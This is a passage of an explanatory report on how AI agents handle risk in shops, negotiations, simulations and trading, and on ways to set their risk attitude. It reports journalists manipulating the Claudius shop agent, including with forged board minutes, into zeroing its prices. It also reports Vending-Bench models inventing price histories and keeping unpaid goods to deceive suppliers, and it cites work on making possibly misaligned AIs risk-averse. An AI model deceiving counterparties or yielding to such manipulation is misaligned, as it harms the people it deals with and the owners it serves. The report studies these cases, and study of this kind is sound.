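| Risk-averse | 54,216 | 378 |
| Risk-neutral | 109 | 6.3 |
| Risk-seeking | 246 | 112 |

If customers buy whole units, the first figure implies that the manufacturer's orders had a standard deviation of about 600 units per round. Customers bought only four units on average, and each stage could produce no more than 20, so no sensible degree of caution would explain such orders. The researchers had defined risk aversion as over-ordering to avoid running out, so the higher stocks resulted partly from the instruction, and the supply chain then multiplied them.

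Sharing information helped the risk-averse and risk-neutral supply chains at every stage. In the risk-seeking chain, it made the manufacturer's orders steadier but the retailer's and wholesaler's orders more variable. *A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm* also included default agents, which had no stated risk attitude. The risk-averse agents tended to build up the most stock. The default, risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents did not differ significantly in how much they focused on their own profit.

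The label "risk-averse" can mean opposite things in different ordering tasks. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) told "risk-averse" managers to under-order to avoid being left with unsold goods. In the beer game, running out costs more than holding stock, while a shop selling fresh food may lose more from waste. A tester who tells an agent to be "risk-averse" without naming the loss to avoid could therefore get either larger or smaller orders.

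Testing an agent on a high-margin and a low-margin product can help show whether its orders reflect its attitude to risk or a habit. *Large Language Newsvendor* raised demand to between 901 and 1,200 units, so a sensible order could not lose money overall. GPT-4 ordered an average of 1,112 units of the high-margin product, when 1,125 was best, and 980 of the low-margin one, when 975 was best. A risk-averse manager would order less than the best amount of both products, and a risk-seeking manager would order more. GPT-4 instead erred towards average demand on both, which neither attitude explains.

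One good run of such a test doesn't show that a model is reliable. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) compared beer-game agents with more than 100 students. Their best set-up, which used the small model Qwen-3 4B, had average costs up to 80% lower than those of the student teams. But with many earlier models, total costs varied between identical runs by 13% to 46% of the average. Even when customers bought the same amounts, random differences between a model's answers could grow from stage to stage and week to week. Taking several answers at each step did not solve this problem. Further training helped more, and giving each agent a fixed budget also prevented many panic orders.

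### Claude runs a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an agent that ran a real shop for about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products and prices, decided when to restock and answered customers on the office's messaging system. It could search the web, keep notes and ask people to do physical work. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

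Claudius lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others made similar requests. Claudius quoted prices without checking costs, and its largest fall in value came after it bought many metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. Customers talked it into discount codes, and it gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all its customers. When an employee pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days.

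These losses look reckless, but selling at a loss because a customer asked is not risk-seeking. A risk-seeking chooser accepts a worse average for the chance of a large gain, and a sale below cost offers no such chance. Suppose an agent buys a cube for $80 and sells it for $60. Its records could show why:

| Cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Wrong belief | The agent had recorded a cost of $50 |
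| Pliability | It had the right cost but lowered the price when a customer asked |
| Taste for risk | It knew there was a 10% chance of selling for $200 and otherwise only $60, an average of $74 |
| Bad luck | It had good reason to expect a 90% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $60, an average of $96 |

Claudius's mistake with the cubes seems to have come from a wrong belief about their costs, which it had not looked up, and its eagerness to please made the mistake worse. The discounts came mostly from that same eagerness. Claudius also failed to take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Caution doesn't explain this, since it could have asked for the money before ordering.

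In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop's agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for each item, and it gained a browser for comparing prices, a system for tracking customers and orders, and a way to collect payment before buying. New instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before answering requests, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. It still needed a person to make purchases. By the end, weeks with negative profit margins had largely stopped, although the business had also opened machines in New York and London.

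Anthropic considers the checking procedure one of the most effective changes. It is less sure about adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, as manager. After Anthropic added Seymour, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. When Claudius asked to be lenient with customers over money, Seymour approved about eight times as often as it refused. A separate agent for custom clothing and gifts did better, partly because its job was clearly different. It is unclear how much profit came from each change, since the model, tools and instructions all changed and customers were growing tired of asking for deals.

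One proposal in the second phase was a real gamble. An engineer asked to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Seymour proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of a supplier's range of $0.50 to $0.80. The shop would pay the difference if the price rose and receive it if the price fell. The shop would lose $60 (400 × $0.15) at $0.80 a pound and gain $60 at $0.50. If the price doubled to $1.30, it would lose $260.

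A risk-neutral shop would have no reason to accept this contract unless it expected onions to get cheaper. Seymour had gathered current prices, but its published message praised the idea without weighing the possible loss. That looks more like enthusiasm for a customer's suggestion than a preference for risk. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions, and Seymour cancelled the plan.

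### Customers who push and agents that bargain

Anthropic also let journalists at The Wall Street Journal try to trick the shop. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 took part and twice got Claudius to cut all its prices to zero, first by persuading it to embrace its "communist roots" and later by showing it forged board minutes that suspended its manager's authority. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, gave them all away, and ended more than $1,000 in the red.

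Claudius made the first price cut because it was too easily persuaded. The forged minutes gave it a false belief, although a careful shopkeeper would have checked them. More caution about risk would not have prevented either mistake, because Claudius could have tried to avoid losses and still believed that the board had ordered free goods. These customers were also trying to make it fail, so the size of the loss is little evidence of how much it would lose with ordinary customers.

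In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents represented both buyers and sellers. The company gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained without consulting them. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its owner a snowboard he already had, a mistake that shows missing information rather than a taste for risk.

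Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, a random half of the participants had the small Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus on average got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle for $38.

A bargainer that settles early may be avoiding the risk of no deal, but it may also have undervalued the item. When selling a lab-grown ruby, Haiku asked for $40 and accepted $35, while Opus asked for $60 and got $65 after several buyers competed. Haiku's low opening price suggests that valuation or bargaining skill affected the outcome, in addition to any caution. Owners who told their agents to bargain aggressively also set higher asking prices, and once the researchers accounted for this, the instruction had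 no significant effect on prices.

People barely noticed when their agent got them a poor result. They rated the fairness of Opus's and Haiku's deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people whose agent was Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their results from Haiku. An owner's satisfaction is therefore a weak test of an agent, and comparing prices for the same item is a much better one.

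### A simulated year in business

A simulation can repeat a long task that would take too long in an office. Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. As Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes, the model manages stock, prices and daily fees while dealing with dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. The score is its final bank balance. These averages come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a leaderboard based on five runs per model, and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a September post that gave those three models six runs each:

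| Model | Average final balance | Published margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |

Single gambles again seem to be a poor guide to how models act over many steps. GPT-5.6 Sol chose almost perfectly consistently when Mikaelson and colleagues reworded their gamble. Opus 5 was less consistent but earned at least as much in this test. Opus 5.5, which often refused to choose between gambles, still ran the business for a year.

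An agent's final balance doesn't measure its attitude to risk. Suppose one agent always ends with $15,000, while another ends with $20,000 in four runs and goes bankrupt in the fifth. The second has the higher average, at $16,000, but an owner with one shop might sensibly choose the first. To compare the agents' attitudes to risk, a tester would need the lowest balance in each run, the share of cash tied up in stock and the number of bankruptcies.

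A model can also reach a high balance by taking risks that the score leaves out. Andon Labs found that all three models in its September post deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate deliveries. A real shop that did any of these things could face a lawsuit or lose its supplier.

Small differences in the ranking mean little. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by $1,562, but five runs of each model are too few to say which is better. The standard error of the difference is about $1,110 even if the published margins are standard deviations of single runs, the reading most favourable to the ranking. If single runs have a standard deviation of $2,000, a tester would need about 32 runs of each model for a $1,000 difference to be twice its standard error.

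### Trading with real money

Live trading adds real losses, but the trader can't rerun the same market. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over a fortnight, using the same instructions. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* reported these results:

| Model | Profit or loss |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek | +$489 |
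| Claude Sonnet | −$3,081 |
| Grok | −$4,531 |
| Gemini | −$5,671 |
| ChatGPT | −$6,267 |

Together, the models lost 28% of their money. The final figures also don't show large drawdowns, which are falls from a high point to a later low one. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* showed DeepSeek up 46% earlier in the contest. It finished up 5%, a fall of at least 28% from its peak balance. ChatGPT recovered slightly after being down 75%. A principal who stopped any agent that fell 25% would have stopped both before the contest ended.

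Gemini made 238 trades and Claude 38. Nof1 found that trading costs dominated the early results because fees wiped out the models' small gains. If each trade cost 0.2% of the starting money, Gemini's trades would have cost about 48% of it and Claude's about 8%. Paying that much for trades with little expected gain reflects a wrong belief about their value rather than a taste for risk. The direction of the bets mattered too. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini bet on falling prices more than the others did, while Claude rarely did.

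To infer an agent's attitude to risk, a tester needs to know both the size of its stake and its own estimate of its chances. Suppose an agent stakes 40% of its capital on an even-money bet. If it estimated a 55% chance of winning, the stake under Kelly's rule would be only 10%, so the agent took far too much risk for an owner with logarithmic utility. If it estimated an 80% chance, the stake under the rule would be 60%, so the agent was cautious.

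About two weeks of trading is far too short to separate skill from luck. An excellent trader might earn 50% a year on average with a volatility of 50%. Over 17 days, that trader's average gain would be 2.3% with a standard deviation of 10.8%, so the trader would lose money about 41% of the time. When several models compete, winning is also weak evidence of skill. If six traders with no skill had independent results with a standard deviation of 25%, the chance that at least one would gain 22% or more is about 72%.

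Making more trades doesn't necessarily provide more evidence, because 50 bets on rising cryptocurrency prices in the same week are close to one large bet. A steadier investment can take decades to evaluate. The fund in the earlier portfolio example earned 5 percentage points a year more than a safe account, with a volatility of 18%. Its average extra return would be twice its standard error only after (2 × 18 / 5)² = 52 years.

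In a second contest, HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* had models trade currencies live. Returns ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek. Qwen had also won the first contest, but DeepSeek had finished second in it. Neither more trading nor more risk reliably brought higher returns. Even Qwen's two wins are weak evidence of skill, because the contests used different markets and possibly different versions of the models.

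### Finding the cause in a simulation

A company can learn more about an agent's attitude to risk by changing one condition at a time in a simulation of its own business. The shop could run its ordering agent for a simulated year with 600 in the bank and again with 60,000, with the same customers and prices. An agent that takes account of the shop's reserves should order more cautiously when it has only 600. If it doesn't, its results on single gambles are a poor guide to how it will manage the shop's money.

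The shop could next give the agent the true range of demand instead of past sales. If the agent's results improved, the difference would show how much its wrong beliefs about demand had hurt them. The shop could also compare results when simulated customers ask for discounts with results when they pay the listed price, to measure how easily the agent gives in to requests. Running each version many times with different random demand would show how much of the result was luck, and repeating it with identical demand would show how much came from random variation in the model's answers.

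## Setting a model's risk attitude

If the shop's simulations show that its agent takes more or less risk than the owner wants, the owner can give the model different instructions, train it, or have it estimate the odds while ordinary software makes the choice. New instructions take the least effort, so most companies will try them first.

### Labels

The simplest instruction is a label such as "be cautious". In *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* (October 2025), Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues told ten models to act as a "highly cautious and risk-avoiding individual" and, separately, as an adventurer who loves risk. The models then made Holt and Laury's ten choices between a safer and a riskier option. In the first choice, the safer option has a 10% chance of paying $2.00 and otherwise pays $1.60, while the riskier one has a 10% chance of paying $3.85 and otherwise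 pays $0.10. The chance of the higher prize in both options rises by ten percentage points with each choice. A risk-neutral chooser takes the safer option in the first four choices, then switches to the riskier one.

Most of the models changed their choices substantially to fit the label. Llama 3.1 8B hardly responded, and DeepSeek-chat became risk-seeking when told to be cautious. Mazyaki and colleagues scored each model by the distance between its choices under the two labels, but an ordinary distance scores a shift in the wrong direction as highly as an equal shift in the right one.

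A principal may not need a large shift, either. On this list, a chooser with no other money takes the safer option six times with square-root utility and eight times with logarithmic utility, and "cautious" describes both. Such words also leave open which loss to avoid, which is how "risk-averse" came to mean larger orders in one inventory experiment and smaller orders in another. "Avoid running out of milk, even if we throw some away" is a better instruction because it specifies the loss that matters.

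### Personas

A persona gives the model a whole character to imitate. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on 400 invented people, half of them women. In the easiest task, the model classified each person as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving. Llama classified 94.5% of the women as risk-averse, but only 24.5% of the men.

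In the next task, the model had to invest $10 as that person would. Llama put an average of $5.11 into a stock fund for the women and $6.33 for the men. It also invested less for people in their fifties than for those in their twenties. In the hardest task, a choice list, the differences between the sexes and between age groups disappeared. By the fitted formula, Llama's choices about gains were even slightly risk-seeking for both sexes, although it had just labeled nearly all the women risk-averse.

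In the later published version, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduced a Risk Disparity Score to assess whether the risk-taking in a model's answers suits each persona. They again found that models did reasonably well in simple settings and worse in complex economic decisions. A company that asks its model to describe a customer's attitude to risk therefore can't assume the model will make choices that match it.

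Personas can also bring in stereotypes. In tests by Mazyaki and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was more cautious when told it was a woman than when told it was a man, while the GPT models showed no such change. If the shop tells its agent to act as "a careful 55-year-old shopkeeper", it may get the model's assumptions about 55-year-olds as well as the care, even though age is less relevant than the shop's reserves.

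### Numerical rules

A more exact instruction gives the model a utility function. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used one with constant absolute risk aversion, which means that the chooser's attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how much money they already have. If α measures the risk aversion and X is the uncertain payoff, the certainty equivalent is

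−(1/α) × ln(average of e^(−α*X*))

They set α at 0.01 per dollar. For a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, the average in the brackets is 0.5 × e⁻¹ + 0.5 = 0.684, so the certainty equivalent is −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. A model that follows the rule takes a sure $39 over this gamble but turns down a sure $37.

The value of α has to suit the principal's stakes. With the same α, a 50% chance of any prize, however large, is worth at most $69, which would be absurd for most companies. Dividing the coefficient of relative risk aversion from the portfolio example by the principal's wealth gives a suitable α. An owner with $1 million and a relative risk aversion of 4 needs an α of 0.000004. The 50% chance of $100 is then worth just under $50, and a 50% chance of $100,000 is worth about $45,000.

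Dhoot and colleagues tested four open-weight models, and all four readily followed the rule when their instructions included it as part of a longer description of a risk-averse character. In versions of the models trained on these descriptions, adding worked examples usually made the choices worse, and listing the utility of various sums had mixed effects. An instruction works only while it is in the model's context, so if an update to the agent's software drops it, the model returns to its default risk attitude.

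### What the instructions leave out

Even an exact rule may not cover every decision. Suppose the shop tells its agent how much risk to take when choosing order sizes. A supplier then offers 10% off a $12,000 contract if the shop pays for all six months in advance. There is a 5% chance that the supplier will go bankrupt straight away and keep the money. Paying in advance saves an average of 0.95 × $1,200 − 0.05 × $10,800 = $600, so a risk-neutral agent would accept, but a small shop might not survive losing $10,800. If the agent applies the rule only to order sizes, it will use its default risk attitude to decide whether to accept the offer.

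Buchanan and Foster point out that no principal can state their preferences in advance for every decision an agent will face. They cite experiments by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) as evidence that this gap has consequences. An instruction about total losses, such as "never risk more than $2,000 on one supplier", would have covered both the orders and the advance payment.

Buchanan and Foster also cite Ellis and Huang (2026), who approach the problem from the principal's side. One difficulty is that few owners know their coefficient of risk aversion, but they can work it out from a choice they understand. If an owner with $100,000 would accept no less than a sure $4,500 in place of a 50% chance of $10,000, their coefficient is about 4. Asking several such questions is better than asking one, because people's answers are often inconsistent.

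### Training a model to a target

Training changes the model itself, so its risk attitude no longer depends on the instructions. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B to reach two target values of β, their measure of risk aversion. The targets were 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and 0.0045.

For each pair of investments, they used the target β to calculate how much more one investment was worth than the other. They converted this difference into the odds with which the model should pick each letter, then adjusted the model's weights until its actual odds were close to those. For the earlier choice between investments returning 6% and 11%, the fitted formula implies that the nearly risk-neutral version picks the riskier investment 99% of the time and the other version picks it about two thirds of the time.

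Training only on these odds also made the models much more easily swayed by a useless third option, and their scores on that test fell from 0.92 to 0.59 for the higher target and 0.36 for the lower one. Buchanan and Foster then added penalties for changing the odds when such an option appeared, for favouring a position and for answering with anything except the letters on offer. The scores recovered to 0.80 and 0.95. Each final version took less than three hours to train.

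On investments that the models had not seen, the estimated values of β were 0.000087 and 0.004560. By Buchanan and Foster's own standard errors, neither target lies within the 95% margin of error, although they write that both do. These differences are still too small to matter to most investors. The range of targets is a bigger limitation. A β of 0.0045 corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.9, and the untrained model was more risk-averse than that on the same prompt. An owner with a coefficient of 4 would need a β of about 0.02, which Buchanan and Foster didn't try.

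They also tested only choices between portfolios, answered with one letter. Their results don't show whether the attitude would carry over to choosing suppliers or last through several minutes of reasoning.

### Whether a trained attitude carries over

The best evidence on how to set a model's risk attitude comes from research with a different purpose. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources in case they turn out to have harmful goals. Such a system would prefer a good chance of a modest payment for cooperating to a small chance of gaining far more by rebelling. Developers can afford to train on real choices only when the stakes are low, so the learned risk aversion has to carry over to choices with enormous stakes.

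Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether risk aversion learned from low-stakes questions carries over to astronomically high stakes. Before training, the small model they used, Qwen3-8B, chose the safe option in about 2% of the high-stakes questions. According to the workshop abstract, low-stakes training on worked answers raised this to around 65%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, raised it to 46%. The risk aversion carried over, but a company would be unlikely to accept an agent that ignored its risk policy in a third of its largest decisions.

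Dhoot and colleagues trained a model on a description of risk-averse behaviour instead of on worked gambles. The model answered open-ended questions about uncertain decisions, such as how to divide a research budget. A copy of the model with that description in its instructions scored the answers, and training moved the model towards the answers the copy would give. None of the questions was a simple choice between two gambles with stated odds.

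The researchers then changed the form of the test by hiding the decision inside a longer piece of work, making the model act through a tool, replacing percentages with words, or asking it to divide a budget freely. On the two Qwen models, the best version trained on a description made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on worked gambles. It also did better than the same model with the description in its instructions. When there was no list of options, the versions trained on gambles often put the whole budget into the risky choice.

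On the two Gemma models, however, training on gambles worked at least as well as training on a description. One Gemma model trained on a description was too cautious on every close question, and it answered without calculating. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which was unintended. An agent with that preference might choose a supplier that offers an immediate discount but costs more over the year.

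Training models to match personas has had more limited success. Liu, Yang and Tam paired each persona with a statement that fitted its supposed attitude and one that didn't, and trained the models to prefer the first. The published version reports improvement in how the models treated losses. But the personas' supposed attitudes came from the models' own classifications, so a model that classifies nearly every woman as risk-averse would be trained to act on that stereotype.

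### Caution from safety training

A company can also change a model's risk attitude by accident. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 models five tests of risk attitude, asking each question 100 times. The tests included a $10 bet, a choice among six gambles and an investment split between a stock index fund and government bonds. Models with better safety rankings tended to be more cautious, but the link was weak. On two of the tests, the safety ranking explained less than a tenth of the variation in caution.

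To look for a cause, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned five of the models on 178 questions with good and bad answers, chosen to teach harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. For example, the good answer to a request for bomb-making instructions was a refusal. They then repeated the risk tests. Across the five models, a 10% rise in the ethics score went with a fall of 2% to 8% in risk appetite, depending on the test. In the $10 bet, the stake fell by about 81 cents.

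Mistral 7B, which had started with the lowest ethics scores, changed a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues also trained separate versions of it on each of the three values:

| Mistral's extra training | Stake in the $10 bet | Investment in the stock fund, from 0 to 10 | Average forecast, from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.65 | 5.84 | 0.124 |
| Harmlessness | $3.62 | 5.40 | 0.050 |
| Helpfulness | $4.71 | 6.92 | 0.043 |
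| Honesty | $3.77 | 6.26 | 0.009 |
| All three | $1.05 | 3.49 | 0.001 |

All the trained versions staked less on the bet, but those trained only on helpfulness or only on honesty put more into the stock fund. Only the version trained on all three values was clearly more cautious in both the bet and the investment.

Instructions couldn't easily undo this. When told to be risk-loving, the original Mistral staked more than $8, while the version with all three kinds of training staked nothing. However, the bet offers a 33% chance to "win two and a half times the amount you bet", with the whole stake lost otherwise, and doesn't make clear whether the winnings include the stake. If they don't, each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average. If they do, each dollar loses about 17 cents, and even a risk-neutral model should stake nothing. The stock fund doesn't have this ambiguity, and when told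 to be risk-loving, the same version invested only 3.92 out of 10 in it, compared with 7.23 for the original.

The 2% to 8% estimate warrants caution because it comes from only five of the 50 models. GPT-4o's ethics scores were already high and didn't rise with the extra training, and its risk-taking hardly changed, so its result provides little evidence about the cause. Ouyang and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model on 178 unrelated questions. Mistral's score for recognising sentiment fell from 70% to 17%, so the training may have damaged the model as well as improving its ethics.

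### Forecasts that shrink towards zero

The last column of the table comes from a more realistic task. Ouyang and colleagues gave the Mistral versions transcripts of large US companies discussing their results with investors between 2015 and 2019. Each version predicted whether the company would increase or cut its capital spending over the next year. A substantial increase scored 1, a substantial cut scored −1, and the researchers averaged the scores for each transcript.

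With all three kinds of training, the forecasts were almost zero on average. Ouyang and colleagues warn that a business relying on such a model could invest far too little. But a score of zero could mean either "no change" or "no information is provided", so the model may have been declining to guess rather than predicting weak investment. Declining to guess could sometimes be the right answer for a model trained to be honest.

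Training on a single value seemed to make the forecasts more useful. All three single-value versions predicted actual spending two quarters later. The original model did so only weakly, and the version trained on all three values did not do so reliably. After adjusting for how widely the scores varied, the harmlessness version's forecasts were nearly three times as informative as the original's. But none of the forecasts added much to what the companies' past spending and finances showed.

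### Whether newer models weaken the finding

Most of the newest models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested are nearly risk-neutral when the stakes are small, although their developers also train them for safety. Safety training therefore doesn't have to leave a model risk-averse. Later training in reasoning may offset any caution that safety training causes, or developers may now use safety methods that affect risk attitude less. Neither study tested these explanations.

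The effect on Mistral could still be real despite the trend, because Ouyang and colleagues mostly tested small or older models and asked for answers without any working. A company that fine-tunes its own small model should therefore repeat its choice list afterwards, even if the training had nothing to do with risk (for example, if it was meant to make the model more polite to customers).

### Letting software make the choice

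A company can avoid some of these problems by asking the model only for estimates and having ordinary software apply the company's utility function and limits. The software then makes the decision instead of the model. Sun and colleagues used the same separation for a different purpose, to measure a model's risk attitude.

Suppose a retailer needs stock that it can sell for $30,000 this season. Alder charges $20,000 and always delivers on time. Birch charges $16,000, but if its delivery is late, the retailer misses the season and loses everything it paid. The model reads the quotes and Birch's delivery record, and estimates a 10% chance of a late delivery. The figures are invented:

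| Supplier | Possible profit | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | $10,000 for certain | $10,000 |
| Birch | 90% chance of $14,000, 10% chance of losing $16,000 | $11,000 |

The owner has a risk aversion of 4, which the software represents by giving final wealth *w* a utility of −1/*w*³. If the retailer has $500,000, ordering from Birch leaves it with either $514,000 or $484,000. The certainty equivalent of that gamble is a profit of about $10,660, so the software chooses Birch. If the retailer has only $50,000, the certainty equivalent of the same order falls to about $5,100, and the software chooses Alder.

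The owner can add a fixed limit, such as rejecting any order with more than a 5% chance of losing over a quarter of the reserves. For the smaller retailer, this rules out Birch before the software calculates any utilities. The model can't override the limit, and when the retailer's reserves grow, someone only has to update one number.

The model can still affect the choice through its estimates, because Birch is better only if its chance of being late is low enough:

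| Retailer | Birch is better if its chance of being late is below |
|---|---|
| $50,000 in reserves, risk aversion of 4 | 3.8% |
| $500,000 in reserves, risk aversion of 4 | 12.0% |
| Risk-neutral | 13.3% |

Suppose the true chance is 10%, but a cautious model reports 15%. The larger retailer's software then picks Alder, which costs the retailer $1,000 in expected profit, or about $660 after allowing for risk. Someone checking the code would not find the error, because the utility function is correct. For this retailer, an error of five percentage points in the estimate matters more than whether risk aversion is set to 4 or zero.

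Asking a model for estimates instead of a decision reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Zheng's experiment with images, the models' probabilities stayed accurate while their choices changed, but the Mistral forecasts show that training can change estimates too. The company should ask for the most accurate figure, with no safety margin, because the software already allows for risk and adding a margin would count it twice.

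A model's estimates are easier to check than its risk attitude. If the model keeps predicting a 15% chance of late delivery and the true rate is 10%, the difference should become clear after about 150 deliveries. The software can then correct for the error until the model changes. But as with the bank's rejected borrowers, the retailer learns nothing about suppliers its software always turns down unless it places a few small orders with them or uses another buyer's records.

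### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cost | Precision | Durability | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Minutes | Low, with a direction but no amount | Lost if the instruction disappears; may change with a new model | A short choice list shows whether the model responds |
| Persona | Minutes | Low, and may add stereotypes | Same as a label | Hard, because the effect varies between tasks |
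| Numerical rule | A few hours to work out the number | High if the model applies it correctly | Same as a label | Anyone can repeat the calculation |
| Fine-tuning | Training data, computing time and repeated tests | High on choices like those in training, uncertain on others | Lasts as long as the company keeps that model | Needs tests on new kinds of decision |
| Choice made by software | Programming, plus estimates for every option | Exact for the stated utility, but no better than the estimates | Survives a change of model, though the estimates need checking again | The code is readable, and results can test the estimates |

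Software suits frequent purchases whose possible results a company can list, such as stock orders. It is harder to use in a negotiation, where the options change with each message. A better starting point for negotiations is a numerical rule that includes the company's reserves and a firm spending limit, which the company can test in a day. Fine-tuning makes most sense for a company that already runs its own open-weight model and has thousands of similar decisions to make, because it must repeat the training and tests for each new model.

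## When many organisations use the same few models

A firm that doesn't set its agent's risk attitude gets the model's default. If many firms leave it unset and rely on the same few models, their agents may all take similar risks and sell at the same time. A firm could not see this pattern in its own records, where each decision may look sensible.

### How one default spreads

Suppose a pension fund, an insurer and a family investment office each tell an agent running on the same model to "manage this portfolio and avoid large losses". None of them says how large a loss is too large, so the model has to choose a limit. It may choose much the same limit for all three, whereas human managers might well have chosen different ones. If the three organisations also own the same shares, each sale by one lowers the price and brings the other two closer to their limits.

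Now consider 100 funds with equal holdings in one company, whose shares start at 100. Each fund sells everything once the price has fallen by its loss limit, and each sale lowers the price by another 0.05. Bad news takes one point off the price every day for ten days. In one version, the funds' limits range evenly from 5% to 15%. In the other, a single model gives every fund a limit of 10%. The figures are invented:

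| Total fall caused by the news | Varied limits: funds that have sold | Price | Shared limit: funds that have sold | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| 6 | 20 | 93 | 0 | 94 |
| 8 | 60 | 89 | 0 | 92 |
| 9 | 80 | 87 | 0 | 91 |
| 10 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 85 |

When the funds have different limits, 20 funds sell each day from the sixth day onwards, and their sales double the effect of the news. With a shared limit, the market is calmer for nine days, and then all 100 funds sell on the tenth.

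The price ends at 85 in both versions only because the example assumes that each sale has the same effect however many others are selling. Real buyers need time to raise cash and decide what the shares are worth. If 100 sales on one day each lowered the price by 0.15, it would drop from 91 to 76.

Using several models doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose five models supply limits of 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%, each to 20 funds. When the news has lowered the price to 92, the first 20 funds sell and push it to 91, which is the second group's limit. That group pushes it to 90, and so on until all 100 funds have sold and the price is 87. The average limit is still 10%, but the selling starts two days earlier than with one shared limit. The selling spreads because each group lowers the price by one point, enough to reach the next group's limit. If the limits were two points apart, the selling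 would stop after the first group.

Financial Institutions News, summarising the Bank of England's concerns, notes that weaknesses in popular models could also lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly rejects 20% of sound applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a sound applicant who tries all five has about a 0.03% chance of being rejected by all of them. If all five use the same model and information, the chance could be as high as 20%.

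### Same model, similar training or same news

Agents can act alike because they run on the same model, because different models had similar training, or because they all read the same news. These causes need different remedies.

When many firms use the same model, they can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 100 firms each use an agent that has a 5% chance of misreading a company's results and selling by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, five agents sell on average, and the chance that 20 or more sell is about one in ten million. If the agents all run on one model and always make the mistake together, there is a 5% chance that all 100 sell. The average is still five, so testing each agent separately would give the same error rate in both cases. Firms could reduce the risk of selling together by using different models.

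Using different models won't help much if their developers have trained them towards the same attitude to risk. In the study of lifetime financial advice, two OpenAI models and one from Google gave advice that implied almost the same risk aversion. Several of the newest models are nearly risk-neutral on simple gambles but become cautious when the money belongs to a pension fund. A fund that switched between these developers might get the same default attitude, so it would do better to state its own risk limit. Models from different developers don't always act alike, though. The six in the cryptocurrency contest traded very differently despite having the same instructions.

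Shared news can influence people and simple programs as well as language models. If a widely used data service reports a company's profit with a missing zero, funds with different models and different limits may all sell. They would need a second data source to catch the error, and changing the model would help little.

### Traders in simulated markets

To see whether models copy each other, researchers can put them in classic market experiments. In a simplified version, a share will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier traders did. Two traders have bought, which suggests that both had good hints. The third has a bad hint. Two good hints and one bad one make the chance that the share is worth 100

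(0.7² × 0.3) / (0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) = 70%

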